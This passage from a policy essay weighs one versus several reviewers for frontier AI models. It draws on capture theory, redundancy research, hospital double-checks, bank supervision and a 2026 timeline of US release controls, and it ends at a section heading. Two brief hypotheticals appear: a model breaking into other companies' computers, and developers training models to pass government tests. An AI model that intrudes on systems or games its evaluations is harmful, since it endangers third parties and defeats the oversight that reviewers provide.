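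Some governments will want to let developers choose their reviewers, either to encourage competition or because they can't get a stricter law passed. They could borrow from the rules for banks and medical devices by requiring developers to disclose every reviewer they had approached, keeping unfavourable findings in force after a change of reviewer, and barring developers from changing reviewers during a dispute. They could also require a second approval from a reviewer the developer didn't choose. Standards would then be at least as high as the second reviewer's, provided that reviewer wasn't less thorough because the first had already done a review.

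Under the stronger rule, developers would have little reason to court the reviewers and more reason to court the body that assigns them. That body would need protection from the industry and from politicians, as a single gatekeeper would.

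## Whether one agency is easier to capture

Developers who can't choose their reviewer can still try to influence it. Economists disagree about whether that would be easier with one agency or with several. Some argue that when there are several, each holds only part of the evidence, so a firm gains less by winning one over. Others reply that a large agency with a reputation to lose is harder to win over.

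### Why an industry might want a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can do things for an industry that it can't do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. A few large firms may each gain millions from a friendly rule, so they pay for lobbyists and campaign donations. The same rule may cost each member of the public only a few dollars, so few people organise against it.

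Frontier AI has few firms and large stakes, which are the conditions for capture in Stigler's theory. A costly approval process could also protect the leading labs from smaller rivals. But we can't infer from the theory how many agencies to have, since an industry that can win over one might also win over two.

### How splitting the evidence could help

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) assume that regulators are self-interested and might collude with the firm they regulate. They show that dividing the work among several regulators can protect the public better than giving it all to one.

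In a simplified example, a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a model with a dangerous fault, and either of two tests can reveal the fault. If one agency runs both tests, the developer can spend up to $100 million persuading its officials to keep quiet, perhaps with well-paid jobs later. To keep the officials honest, the government would have to make an honest report worth more than $100 million to them.

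If two agencies run one test each and a report from either stops the release, the developer must persuade both to stay silent. It can't offer both more than $50 million each, so a reward slightly above $50 million would lead at least one to report the fault. If one agency expects the other to report anyway, its own silence is worth nothing to the developer, so it won't get an offer.

Keeping each agency's findings secret from the other also helps. An agency that doesn't know what the other has found can't tell how much its own silence is worth to the developer. If it wants to make an offer that the developer will accept in every case, it has to ask for less than it would if it knew the other's findings.

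The main weakness of such arguments, according to *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000), is that they assume the regulators won't collude with each other. If the two agencies cooperated perfectly, they would behave like one. The example also depends on each agency being able to stop the release on its own. If approval from either one were enough, the developer could spend the whole $100 million on whichever agency was more willing.

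More agencies can also increase corruption. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1993 that if several officials can each hold up a firm, each may demand a bribe without considering the total. Aubert and Laffont reply that this argument ignores the government's ability to change its officials' incentives. But if a government can't change those incentives, two agencies might each delay safe models to get favours.

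### Inspectors and accident investigators

Reviewers can also divide the work by time. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, compare a single monitor with two, one who inspects the firm before any accident and one who investigates afterwards. A single monitor can collude with the firm over a longer period and in more situations, so the firm can spread its payments over smaller bribes, which are easier to hide. With two monitors, the inspector has to worry that the investigator will discover both the firm's carelessness and the deal that covered it up.

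Canada's transport department once investigated air accidents while also licensing airlines and running airports and air traffic control. Concerns about independence led the government to create a separate safety board. A similar body for AI would probably be cheap, and it couldn't block a safe model because it would have no say over releases. But it would deter a reviewer from being lenient only if investigators could trace accidents to faults the reviewer should have found. It would also do little about a disaster so large that punishing the reviewer afterwards hardly mattered.

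### An agency with a reputation to lose

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, gives the best-known account of how a single agency can resist an industry. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter attributes much of the FDA's strength to its reputation among doctors, scientists, patients and politicians. The thalidomide case did a lot to create that reputation, which gives the agency allies when a company complains to Congress and gives its officials a reason not to approve a drug as a favour.

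Several small agencies would find it harder to build such a reputation, because few people would have heard of any of them. Each would also have less money for its own experts and computers, so it would rely more on the developer's help. Splitting an agency in two may halve what a developer can offer each part, but each part might accept much less than half of what the single agency would. We can't determine from theory alone which effect is larger.

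### What would prove capture

People often call an agency captured when they dislike its decisions. Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They argue that anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that others could dispute it.
2. That policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
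3. That the industry deliberately pursued the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. A weakly captured AI reviewer would therefore be worth keeping while the government tried to improve it.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

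Some doubts about industry influence on the FDA remain despite its reputation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees for the agency's reviews, and in return it has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. In 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

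The FDA said that it couldn't reproduce the figures. A deputy director also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five safety warnings but said that the FDA's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results:

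| | Near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Later withdrawn or given a severe warning, original figures | 14% | 3% |
| The same, corrected figures | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. They suggest that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials finalize the label and plan how to manage the risks. An agency that misses a deadline may quickly lose money, while the damage from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

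In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this result too. They found errors in the data and argued that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected both problems, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had an interest in defending the agency, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong. Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe is still uncertain.

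Even if they did, this would be a doubtful case of capture. The companies got the faster reviews they wanted, but patients' groups wanted them too, and had good reason to think that slow approvals led to deaths. The case is better evidence that a respected agency may accept time pressure in exchange for funding. An AI gatekeeper that depended on developers' fees and had 30 days to review each model would be in a similar position. A second reviewer with the same 30 days would be just as rushed, so letting one reviewer continue testing after release would be more useful.

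### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service had an even worse conflict of interest. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. It had about 1,600 staff, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill.

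Many people blamed the Gulf oil spill on regulatory capture. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) describes an agency that issued drilling permits against its own rules, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft regulations that suited them. The national commission on the spill emphasised other causes. Its co-chairman, Bob Graham, said that the regulators were "consistently outmatched" and that their department lacked expertise (KUNC, *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched*, 2011). He also blamed the government's desire for oil revenue, which he said had led to "revenue trumping safety" (ENR, *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

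The case meets Carpenter and Moss's first two conditions fairly easily, but the third is harder to establish. Rules drafted by companies are good evidence of industry action, yet an agency without enough engineers might accept such drafts because nobody else could write them. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan argued that the agency had largely followed the priorities of politicians and the public, who wanted oil and revenue. If he is right, the oil companies may not have needed to capture it.

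After the spill, the Interior Department gradually divided the agency into a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office. The commission's co-chairs complained that an early version of the split did not go far enough, because the leasing and safety divisions still reported to the same official. Serious blowouts are too rare to show whether dividing the agency made drilling safer.

Leasing and safety remained in separate bureaus for about 15 years, until Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order in July recombining them (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The department had promised better coordination and no loss of safety standards (Bloomberg Government 2026, *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul*). Senior Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight. Separation had not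 protected the bureaus from cuts, since both had already lost scores of staff (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*).

Some AI bills would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. A safety office there could face a conflict between safety and AI exports, like the one the Minerals Management Service faced between safety and oil revenue. If Congress wants to keep the office separate from the department's work promoting business, it should write the separation into law, because a later secretary could reverse a separation made by order.

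### Europe's move to a single bank supervisor

The best evidence that a larger and more distant agency is harder to influence comes from European banking. Until 2014, national authorities supervised the banks in each eurozone country. The European Central Bank (ECB) then took over supervision of the largest banks, mainly those with assets above €30 billion, and national authorities kept the rest.

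*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) used German loan records to see what difference this made. Banking rules require banks with riskier loans to have more capital to cover losses. The banks in the study calculated a "risk weight" for each loan with their own models, which a supervisor had to approve. A lenient supervisor might accept weights that were too low. The study compared how a large bank and a small bank rated the same company when it had borrowed from both.

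Under the national supervisor, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same borrowers, even though their loss rates on these loans were 0.6 points higher. The rules stayed the same when the ECB took over, but the large banks' weights rose by about 7 points relative to the small banks', and the difference disappeared.

The ECB supervises each large bank through a joint team that includes national officials. Across the eurozone, banks with fewer officials from their home country on the team saw a larger increase in their reported risk. This supports the idea that closeness makes supervisors lenient, though the ECB may also have had better staff. Haselmann and colleagues found no sign that national supervisors had favoured banks with heavy losses, which they might have done to protect the local economy. The banks that benefited were large, which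 fits capture. But the study doesn't show what they did to get better treatment, so Carpenter and Moss's third condition is unproven.

*Transnational banking supervision, distance-to-distress and credit risk* (Alves, Marques and Silva, 2022) compares banks supervised by the ECB with similar banks in European countries outside its supervisory system. The results suggest that the move to ECB supervision took banks further from financial distress.

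More distant supervision also had drawbacks. Under the ECB, the large banks' models became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones among the safer loans, which suggests that the new supervisor knew less about local conditions. Large banks also cut their lending to risky companies, and smaller banks under national supervisors took over some of that lending. If a strict AI gatekeeper covered only the largest developers, some risky work might similarly move to companies just below the threshold.

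These results favour one strong agency over many weak ones. But each bank had only one lead supervisor before and after the change, so the study doesn't show what would happen if two agencies each had to approve the same bank. It does suggest that the second reviewer of an American AI model should be some distance from the developer. A reviewer in Brussels has less reason than one in Washington to want an American company to succeed, although it may know less about how the company works.

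### How AI developers influence their reviewers

Evidence about AI is weaker, because there are few approval decisions to study. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised certain goals. They most often mentioned these channels:

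| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are experts' opinions about how influence works, so they can't establish how much it has changed policy. But Laffont and Martimort's theory addresses deals with officials, and most of these channels don't involve such a deal. If developers persuade the whole field that a certain danger is unimportant, two agencies will probably both ignore it.

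Staff move in both directions between developers and safety institutes. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Neither appears to have done anything improper, and an institute that refused to hire from the labs would struggle to find people who understood the models. But testers who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to upset it, and a second institute would recruit from the same small group.

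Political spending has also grown. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. So the industry is divided over regulation, which makes simple capture less likely than Stigler's theory suggests. The division also creates a different risk, that a gatekeeper could favour one developer over its rivals.

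The California and New York bills both lost their requirements for outside evaluation, which may be a case of capture. Developers had lobbied for lighter rules, and the final laws were lighter. But lawmakers could also reasonably have doubted that there were enough competent evaluators. Without evidence of why lawmakers changed the bills, the case meets Carpenter and Moss's second condition much better than their third.

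Developers' control over access also limits what testers can find. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that outside evaluators, including government institutes, often see less of a model than the company's own testers do. Mehta's proposed measure of testing counts an hour with ordinary outside access as a fifth of an hour with full access. The weights are only illustrative, but they show why a government may learn little from a long evaluation. One institute with a legal right of access would be harder to influence than two that developers can refuse access.

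### Whether the law can keep a president out

A president may also want to steer a reviewer. For decades, Congress tried to protect some agencies by letting the president remove their leaders only for good cause, such as neglect of duty.

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without claiming any such cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Slaughter was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. She sued and won in a lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed this protection.

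The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* on 29 June 2026. According to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026), the justices held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that protecting FTC commissioners from at-will removal violated the separation of powers. An AI agency that could block a release would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress probably couldn't protect its leaders from at-will removal either.

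The Court left some exceptions to the president's removal power. It did not let the president fire a Federal Reserve governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. But it had called the Federal Reserve "uniquely structured" in 2025, and an AI agency would find it hard to claim the same status. The majority also said that the removal power need not cover an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", according to the National Law Review.

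That second exception may help a body that only tests models and publishes advice. Congress could try to protect the body's leaders from removal while leaving the release decision to an official the president can fire. The president could still overrule the testers but would find it harder to silence them. The courts have not decided whether they would allow this arrangement for AI, and giving the testers a legal right to enter companies and demand models might make their work executive. Congress may therefore have to limit the testers' powers if it wants to protect their jobs.

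Even the old protection was limited, since the White House already had significant influence over the FTC before the ruling, according to the law firm Weil. The protection may still have given commissioners from the other party a say. The ruling changes little for the main AI bills, which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, where the president already controls the leadership. It mostly weakens the alternative, an independent commission with members from both parties.

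### Which pressures a second body resists

Two separate federal agencies can both answer to the U.S. president, but a state or foreign reviewer does not. The table covers the case where every reviewer must approve.

| Source of pressure | Second federal agency | State or foreign reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's deal with one agency's officials | Protects | Protects in its own market |
| Officials' hopes of a job with a developer | Protects little | Protects little |
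| A developer's refusal of access | Protects only if it can compel access | Protects only if it can compel access |
| Lobbying of Congress | Doesn't protect | Protects, unless Congress overrides state law |
| A president who wants a dangerous model approved | Doesn't protect | Protects in its own market |
| A president who wants a safe model blocked | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |

The last two rows differ because joint approval lets any one reviewer block a model. A second reviewer with a veto makes it harder for a developer to buy approval, but also gives anyone who wants to punish the developer another agency to use. A second body that can only test and publish doesn't create this danger, and its report can show that the evidence didn't support a refusal.

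## Whether more checkers means weaker checking

A second reviewer that is hard to capture may still add little if each reviewer checks less carefully because the other exists. In the earlier example of joint approval, the second reviewer's benefit disappeared once each reviewer's chance of missing a dangerous model rose from 0.2 to about 0.45. Something similar happens in offices when two colleagues check a document and each assumes the other has read the figures. It is less clear how often trained staff do this in dangerous work.

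### When an agency leaves the work to another

Landau compared agencies to aircraft parts, which work equally well whether or not there is a spare. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) instead lets each agency choose its policy or how hard it works. A politician decides how many agencies should handle the same task, knowing that they may not share the politician's aims. Ting finds that extra agencies can help when their aims differ from the politician's. They help less if even one agency's aims are close to the politician's. Several agencies can then do worse than one, because each would rather leave the effort to another.

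A much simpler example than Ting's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a hasty agency misses half of the dangerous models it reviews and a careful one misses 10 percent. Being careful takes 30 units of effort for each dangerous model reviewed, and each one that gets through is as bad for the agency as 100 units of effort. If two agencies must both approve a model, and their errors are independent, the benefit to each of being careful depends on how careful the other is.

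| The other agency | Misses if this agency is hasty | Misses if this agency is careful | What being careful saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't exist | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Is hasty | 25% | 5% | 20 |
| Is careful | 5% | 1% | 4 |

A single agency will be careful, because being careful saves it 40 and costs it 30. With two agencies, neither has enough reason to be careful, whatever the other does. Both are hasty, and together they miss 25 percent of dangerous models, compared with 10 percent for one agency alone.

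This result depends on the agencies caring only about whether the model gets through. If the government instead held each agency responsible for every dangerous model it approved, including those the other agency stopped, being careful would again save 40. To hold agencies responsible in this way, the government would need to record each agency's verdict separately.

Ting also finds that a second agency can be unnecessary if the politician can take the job away from the first. The threat has to be believable, though. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision only after Washington Mutual had collapsed.

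### Three ways that safeguards backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the plants less secure, and he described three ways this could happen. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes much of his argument.

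One risk is that an added part can destroy the whole system. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others fail, but it can also explode. Sagan assumes for illustration that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines too. If failures are rare and an aircraft can fly on one engine, a two-engine aircraft would then crash about 20 percent less often than a single-engine one, and a three-engine aircraft would crash about 20 percent more often than a single-engine one. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. For AI, the equivalent of an exploding engine is a reviewer that leaks a dangerous model.

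Sagan calls the second problem "social shirking", the habit of leaving work to others. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, and that fewer reviewers would have done better. This is a guess, since the reviewers may all have relied on the same faulty drawings, which would be a shared error rather than shirking.

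The third problem is overcompensation, when people take more risks because they feel better protected. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings in each critical rocket joint, the second as a backup for the first. On the cold night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that the first ring might seal too slowly. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle was lost. Sagan attributes the decision to overcompensation, but other writers blame pressure to launch or a culture that had come to accept known faults. A developer could make the same mistake by cutting its own safety testing because two government bodies were also going to test the model.

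### How much shirking would it take?

Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan had given a warning, not evidence that more guards make a plant less secure. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed what happens if each additional guard instead lowers that effectiveness by 15 or 5 percent of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions.

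| Number of guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version implies that six guards would do nothing, which is hard to believe. But adding a second guard helps in every column, including Sagan's. The columns differ mainly in the effect of the third and later guards, so the dispute matters more to a government considering five AI reviewers than to one considering two.

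Bunn points out that guards may also become braver in larger groups, since some guards at nuclear plants said they would run if they felt hopelessly outnumbered. Similarly, an AI tester might find it easier to object to a popular model if another body was likely to object too.

A later simulation gives some support to both sides. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* found that shirking alone wasted effort without making the site less secure, but that the risk of hiring a traitor did make it less secure. However, the model assumed that guards always kept at least 55 percent of their normal effectiveness, which makes it much harder for shirking to cancel the benefit of more guards.

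To address this uncertainty, Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. A government could test AI reviewers in a similar way by giving teams a model with a planted fault. It could tell only some teams that another team would also examine the model, then see whether those teams found the fault less often.

### Double-checking medicines

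Hospitals have run something close to this experiment for decades, since many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is supposed to be independent, meaning the first nurse doesn't tell the second what to expect. If the first nurse does, for example by naming the drug, the check is "primed".

In 2016, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to keep it independent. The nurses almost always did the second check but hardly ever did it independently.

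| Type of second check | Doses that required one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete or none | 231 (6.5%) |

There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without one. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so most were probably harmless. They still found no clear benefit after allowing for differences between nurses, patients and wards. The checks took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which cost the hospital an estimated A$2.7 million a year.

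The result was better when the check was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 remaining doses and made 29 errors per 100 doses on those, compared with 37 on the rest. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure. People may check more carefully when they have a particular doubt than when a rule requires checks on nearly everything. However, the checks weren't assigned at random, and nurses did more of them when they weren't multitasking, so other factors could explain part of the difference.

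The Sydney study included too few independent checks to show whether they work. It also can't separate shirking from priming, since a nurse who has just heard the wrong dose may look carefully and still see what they expect. An Australian review of research up to 2018 found only three good studies of double-checking, two of which measured its effect on errors. In a Finnish hospital, doses with a second check had less than half the odds of an error. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, a third of the pairs told to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of the others, but the two groups handled different drugs. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence that a second check reduces errors.

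The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the review mainly showed a lack of good studies. The institute still recommends independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined why nurses skip these checks or do them badly. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check was unnecessary. Most of these would affect AI reviewers too. Even a diligent tester with two weeks left will be tempted to start from the developer's summary.

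### Silicon Valley Bank's two supervisors

Public agencies can share a task much as nurses do. Silicon Valley Bank had a California charter and belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so the state's banking department and the Federal Reserve both supervised it. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and California closed the bank the next day.

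In the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, put the first blame on the bank's managers. But he also found that supervisors had underestimated the danger as the bank grew, and had not made it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr also blamed weaker rules after a 2018 law, and a change in culture that led examiners to feel they needed more evidence before acting. Examiners began preparing an enforcement agreement with the bank in 2022 but hadn't finished it when the bank failed. California's review in May also found that the state had not done enough to make the bank correct its problems quickly.

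Divided responsibility may have contributed to the delay. The Federal Reserve had the lead role, and California's regulator could easily have assumed that the larger agency would act. The two also did much of their work together, so the bank had two supervisors but not two separate opinions, much as in a primed check.

Yet much of the delay happened inside the Federal Reserve, and the causes Barr described could have slowed a single supervisor just as much. At Washington Mutual, the main supervisor found hundreds of problems and also failed to act. The Silicon Valley Bank case may suggest that a second supervisor causes delay, but it is better evidence that having one doesn't guarantee faster action.

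### Examiners who would rather not know

An examiner may also do less work when someone else makes the decision. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, by the economists Elena Carletti, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez, models a central supervisor that decides what to do about banks but relies on local supervisors for information. This is roughly how the European Central Bank works with national authorities.

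Suppose the local supervisor would close a bank only if its chance of failing were above 60 percent, while the central one would close it at 30 percent. If the local supervisor inspects a bank and estimates the chance at 45 percent, the central supervisor will close it against the local one's wishes. Knowing this, the local supervisor has less reason to inspect closely. Banks may then take more risks because they expect weaker inspections. But a tougher central supervisor also discourages risk, and Carletti and colleagues conclude that either effect could be larger.

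The same problem could weaken separate examination of AI models. A national institute that wanted its country's AI company to succeed might test less thoroughly if it expected a stricter body abroad to act on the results. The deciding body could guard against this by running some tests itself or by choosing examiners who broadly agree with it about how much risk is acceptable.

### What several AI reviewers would cost

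Even if no reviewer becomes less careful, several reviewers would have to share the few people who know how to test frontier models. Several American proposals give reviewers about 30 days with a model, or roughly 20 working days. Suppose a country has 20 specialists, and any team needs 100 person-days to learn how the model works and set up its tests. The specialists have 400 person-days in total, and each additional body they are split among leaves 100 fewer for testing.

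| Number of bodies | Specialists in each | Person-days left for testing, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 300 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but any fixed setup time for a review has this effect, and a shorter review period makes it worse. Four bodies could each meet the deadline and publish a report without having tested much.

Developers lose time too, because their engineers have to arrange access and answer questions for each reviewer. Norman adds to Sagan's list the problem that when safety rules get in the way of work, the most dedicated employees find a way around them, for instance by propping open a locked door. Staff who had to answer four sets of questions would probably write one package and send it to everybody, so all four reviewers would start from the developer's own account of the model.

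Adding reviewers also increases the chance of a leak. If each holder of a dangerous model had a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of five holders would leak it would be nearly 5 percent. Reviewers could reduce this risk by testing the model on secure computers that the developer runs, without holding a copy themselves. However, the developer might then be able to watch the tests and train later models to pass them.

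Delay depends on whether the reviewers work in turn or at the same time. Four reviews of 30 days each would take about four months in sequence, but could finish in 30 days if done simultaneously. Four months is longer than some developers now wait between major models, and nobody benefits from a useful model while it is waiting for approval. Sequential review also reveals the first verdict to the second reviewer if the second receives only models that the first has approved. Simultaneous review avoids this, but the second reviewer then has to examine models that the first would have rejected.

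### What reviewers can safely share

Merging the reviewers would not remove all of these drawbacks. The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that merging agencies to end duplication would probably recreate the same coordination problems inside larger bureaucracies, according to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship. Two departments of one agency can also disagree about who should test what, and outsiders may find the disagreement harder to see.

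It may be better to keep the reviewers separate but have them share routine work. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The platform seems a natural place to start because New York put its AI office inside its financial regulator. A developer could then report an incident once, and a state with few AI experts could learn about it without setting up its own system. This would be especially useful for models that developers use only internally, because no state can examine those by buying access as a customer. More people could leak a report shared this way, so each state should see only what it needs.

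Reviewers could also share the setup work. In the example of the 20 specialists, if one technical team spent the 100 person-days on setup for everybody, each of the four bodies would have up to 75 person-days for testing, instead of none. But they should not share the tests themselves, or they will tend to miss the same dangers. As a rough rule, reviewers can share secure access, incident reports and facts about how the model works, but should keep their test plans and early conclusions to themselves.

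### Keeping the second check real

The second reviewer should examine the model independently, starting from its own list of questions before it reads the developer's summary. No country has enough experts to repeat everything, so only the few dangers that would do the most harm should be tested by both bodies, and one body can test the rest. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals require double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations and provide the staff to do them.

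Each reviewer should also keep its own record of what it tested, what it found and what it didn't have time to do. A joint report doesn't show who missed a fault, which brings back the incentive to leave the work to the others.

Neither reviewer should see the other's verdict before giving its own. A written rule isn't enough to ensure this, because the nurses at the Sydney hospital had one and followed it for 1 percent of the doses. It would be safer for both reviewers to send their conclusions to a third body by the same date, and only then compare them. Urgent dangers should be an exception. For example, a reviewer that discovers a model is breaking into other companies' computers has to warn everybody at once, even though the reviews will no longer be independent.

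Finally, every question needs a named official who has to answer it by a fixed date and can't cite the other reviewer's work as the answer. Where two bodies test for the same danger, each needs its own official. That official's job should continue after the fault is found, until the developer has fixed it or the gatekeeper has decided in writing to accept the risk. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, 31 of its supervisors' findings were still open.

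## What happened when one government controlled releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government decided when two American companies could release their most capable models, although Congress had never created a gatekeeper for AI. This is the closest case so far to a real test of a single gatekeeper, but it is a messy one because several government offices took part, the rules were secret, and some of the evidence comes only from unnamed officials.

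| Date | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order sets up voluntary early access to models | Published text |
| June | Officials reportedly tell CAISI to stop publishing evaluations | A senator's letter that mentions "reports" |
| 12 June | Export controls cut off two Anthropic models | Company statements and government letters |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group only | Company statement |
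| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the export controls | Company statements and a government letter |
| 8 July | Government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Press report |
| By 3 August | White House finishes its testing framework | An unnamed official |
| September | White House asks developers to keep new models from AISI | Unnamed American and British officials |
| 11 October | White House drops that request | One newspaper's report |

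### An order that ruled out licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up a scheme with two parts:

- A classified process would measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director would set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
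- Under a voluntary framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and officials would help to choose those partners.

The order states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, American leadership in AI and protection of critical infrastructure.

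The scheme is narrower than a general safety review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as part of a longer shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security. The threshold depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might not be covered. The order also gave the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, only an advisory role in designing the scheme.

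The length of the review was a political compromise. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

That same month, CAISI may have been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited "reports" of this instruction in a 30 June letter to the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office (Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that CAISI's public work had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

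This evidence is thin because the letter doesn't quote an instruction or give an official reason for one, though a senator from the president's own party had little reason to raise a baseless rumour. The new testing process was classified, so officials may have wanted CAISI's results kept secret too.

### Nineteen days without Fable

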